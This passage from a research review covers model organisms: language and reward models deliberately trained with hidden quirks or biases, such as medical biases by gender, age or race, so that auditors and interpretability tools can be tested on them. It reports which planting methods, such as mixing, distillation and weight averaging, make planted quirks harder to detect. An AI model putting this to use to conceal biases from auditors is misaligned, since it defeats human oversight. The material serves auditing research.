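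With 19 organisms, the 95% confidence interval for the first of these correlations is roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the link is probably real. But the organisms have three different quirks between them. If one quirk were both harder for the tool to read and more damaging to train, the correlation would appear even if damage had no effect on the tool. The comparison of 80 pairs is stronger evidence because both members of each pair have the same rule, but it also shows only a correlation.

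### Biases in medical reasoning

Wang, Bau and Wallace also built model organisms with more realistic biases. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or to choose low doses for Asian patients. Each training set had 1,500 questions with the relevant detail and 500 without it, so that the model would learn to apply the bias only when that detail was present. For all three biases, DPO again did less damage than supervised finetuning, preserving more of the original model's accuracy on other medical questions.

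A language model auditor saw ten biased answers from an organism and could then question the organism or request the output of interpretability tools. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. Across 163 organisms, the auditor did best on race, worse on gender and worst on age. All three tools helped with race, but one, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the average score for age by 0.21.

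This pattern seems to come mostly from what the organisms wrote. The more often an organism mentioned the bias in its reasoning, the more successful the auditor tended to be without tools (rank correlation of +0.79).

Whether higher-quality organisms were easier to read also depended on the bias. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in later layers, and counted how many of the words it listed were relevant. Race-bias organisms with better medical accuracy tended to produce a higher count (ρ = +0.49), but gender-bias organisms with better chat quality tended to produce a lower one (ρ = −0.40). The researchers conclude that their quality checks predict how visible a planted bias will be. That seems too strong, since someone testing a new bias wouldn't know whether higher quality would make it more or less visible.

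### Traces of narrow training

Damage can make a tool look worse than it is, but narrow training can make one look better. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues gave an AI investigator the traces that training had left in each organism's activations and let it send the organism five prompts. The investigator identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best investigator without the traces managed 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

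The traces appeared even on text unrelated to the training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. To test their explanation that the traces came from overfitting, the researchers deleted them from three models. All three got worse at predicting their narrow training data. Two also got better at predicting ordinary text but the third did not, so the results mostly fit the explanation.

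Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data, and their investigator mostly failed when they did so at a ratio of one to one. Szablewski and colleagues used the same ratio but got less consistent results when they tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two of their eight comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. The results may differ partly because mixing weakened the false beliefs in some of Minder and colleagues' models, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the quirks equally strong. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data without a specific need, because it made their organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons.

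Other choices had larger and more consistent effects. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs, and 5.6% when DPO had produced that other model. Using synthetic examples in place of existing ones also made the same quirk harder to identify with most tools. Changing the order of the training data barely mattered for the one quirk they tested this on. Repeating an experiment with several seeds therefore doesn't show whether its result would hold under other training methods.

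### What carries over to reward models

All of these organisms are language models, so applying the results to reward models is an inference. This inference is most plausible for tools that read activations, because a reward model is usually a language model with a different final step. Even the closest comparison to reward models with corrupted labels is indirect, because Szablewski and colleagues list label flipping as one way to build a quirk into preference data but used other methods for their three main quirks.

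The results for the medical auditor apply poorly to ordinary reward models, which return a number without any reasoning, so a diagnostic cannot use an explanation to find a bias.

Damage could still distort the results of diagnostics that use only scores. Suppose that differences in quality normally give a reward model's scores a standard deviation of 4 points, and that careless planting makes the model less sensitive to quality, which halves the standard deviation to 2. A regression that leaves out quality would then need only a quarter as many responses to detect a marker worth 1 point, so the planted bias would be easier to find than a natural bias of the same size in an undamaged reward model. Rewriting tests should be less affected, because both versions of a response have roughly the same quality.

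### Planting weaker and less regular biases

Experimenters can make planted biases more realistic by varying the insertion rate by prompt type. In this hypothetical design, a script inserts a marker into one response of each pair.

| Type of prompt | Share of prompts | Marker goes into the chosen response | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to guides | 20% | 65% | +0.62 |
| Coding | 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
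| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average effect is +0.06 points, close to the average for triple spaces. If changes in score within each type of prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the marker would need about 1,400 responses from the mixture, but only about 13 from how-to guides. A good diagnostic would have to identify how-to guides as a group to test separately. Experimenters should grade the diagnostic on each type of prompt, because an estimate of +0.06 everywhere would have the right average but be wrong for all three types. They also need to measure the reference effect for each type, since the reward model may not learn the boundaries exactly.

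To make the planted bias overlap with quality, experimenters could use a marker that people sometimes value, such as a list. Suppose lists add 0.8 points on how-to prompts in the clean twin and 1.4 in the planted model. A diagnostic run on the planted model should estimate 1.4, but only 0.6 of that comes from the planting. They could then test whether a method that also uses human judgments or a language model judge separates the unwanted part from the rest.

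Experimenters should also test diagnostics on reward models that acquired the same bias in different ways. They could plant the same marker in separate models by insertion, label overrides and selective filtering, then adjust each model until the reference effects match. If a diagnostic recovers the bias in one model but misses it in another, the planting method affects detection in reward models too.

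Wang, Bau and Wallace reduced damage by averaging an organism's weights with those of the original language model, and this method might help with the matching. For one organism with the age bias, giving the original a 20% share left the planted behaviour as strong as before, and increasing that share further brought the organism's reasoning and medical accuracy closer to the original's. Averaging a planted reward model with its clean twin could similarly produce a series of weaker biases without new training runs. The bias might not shrink in proportion to the clean twin's share, so each version would need to be measured separately.

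### Removing a natural bias from one twin

Another option is to reduce a natural bias in a copy of the reward model. A diagnostic should then detect more of the bias in the original than in the copy. This avoids the objection that the bias is artificial.

Bharadwaj and colleagues have already trained suitable copies. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen response. On average, the gap between how often reward models and people preferred responses with an exaggerated feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4%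 for sycophancy, because the training weakened preferences that were not already too strong.

The copies for vagueness and jargon therefore look useful as twins, while those for lists and sycophancy may have new biases. Even the jargon copy might have learned to penalize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon rather than jargon in general. In that case, a diagnostic that also used GPT-4o to rewrite responses would overestimate how much of the bias the training had removed. Using another language model, or responses in which people had written the jargon, would guard against this.

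Fein and colleagues' method gives a twin whose difference from the original is known exactly. With the usual formula for the score, r = w · h + b, deleting the direction p from h lowers the score of each response by

(p · h)(w · p).

If p · h is 3 for one response and w · p is 0.4, the original scores that response 1.2 points higher than the twin does. The formula gives this difference for every response without any rewriting, so experimenters could check whether a diagnostic finds the bias where it is largest.

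Researchers can't know exactly what the deleted direction represents. Fein and colleagues found their length direction by comparing padded and concise answers to mathematics problems, so it may also reflect repetition or a more explanatory tone. In a reward model that had penalised padded answers, deleting the direction raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 on the varied responses in RewardBench 2. The deletion may have removed an unfair penalty on long responses, but the twin's scores still correlate with length. The method also suits only simple biases. For sycophancy, the twin would lose useful agreement along with the bias.

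For fixed strings, experimenters don't need a twin. A script can add "Hope this helps!" or triple spaces to responses and measure the reference effect on the unmodified Skywork-V2-8B. Experimenters could then plant an equally strong effect for another closing phrase in a different reward model and run the same diagnostics on both phrases. If a rewriting test recovered 90% of the planted effect but only 60% of the natural one, its result on planted phrases would overstate how well it works even on the most similar natural biases.
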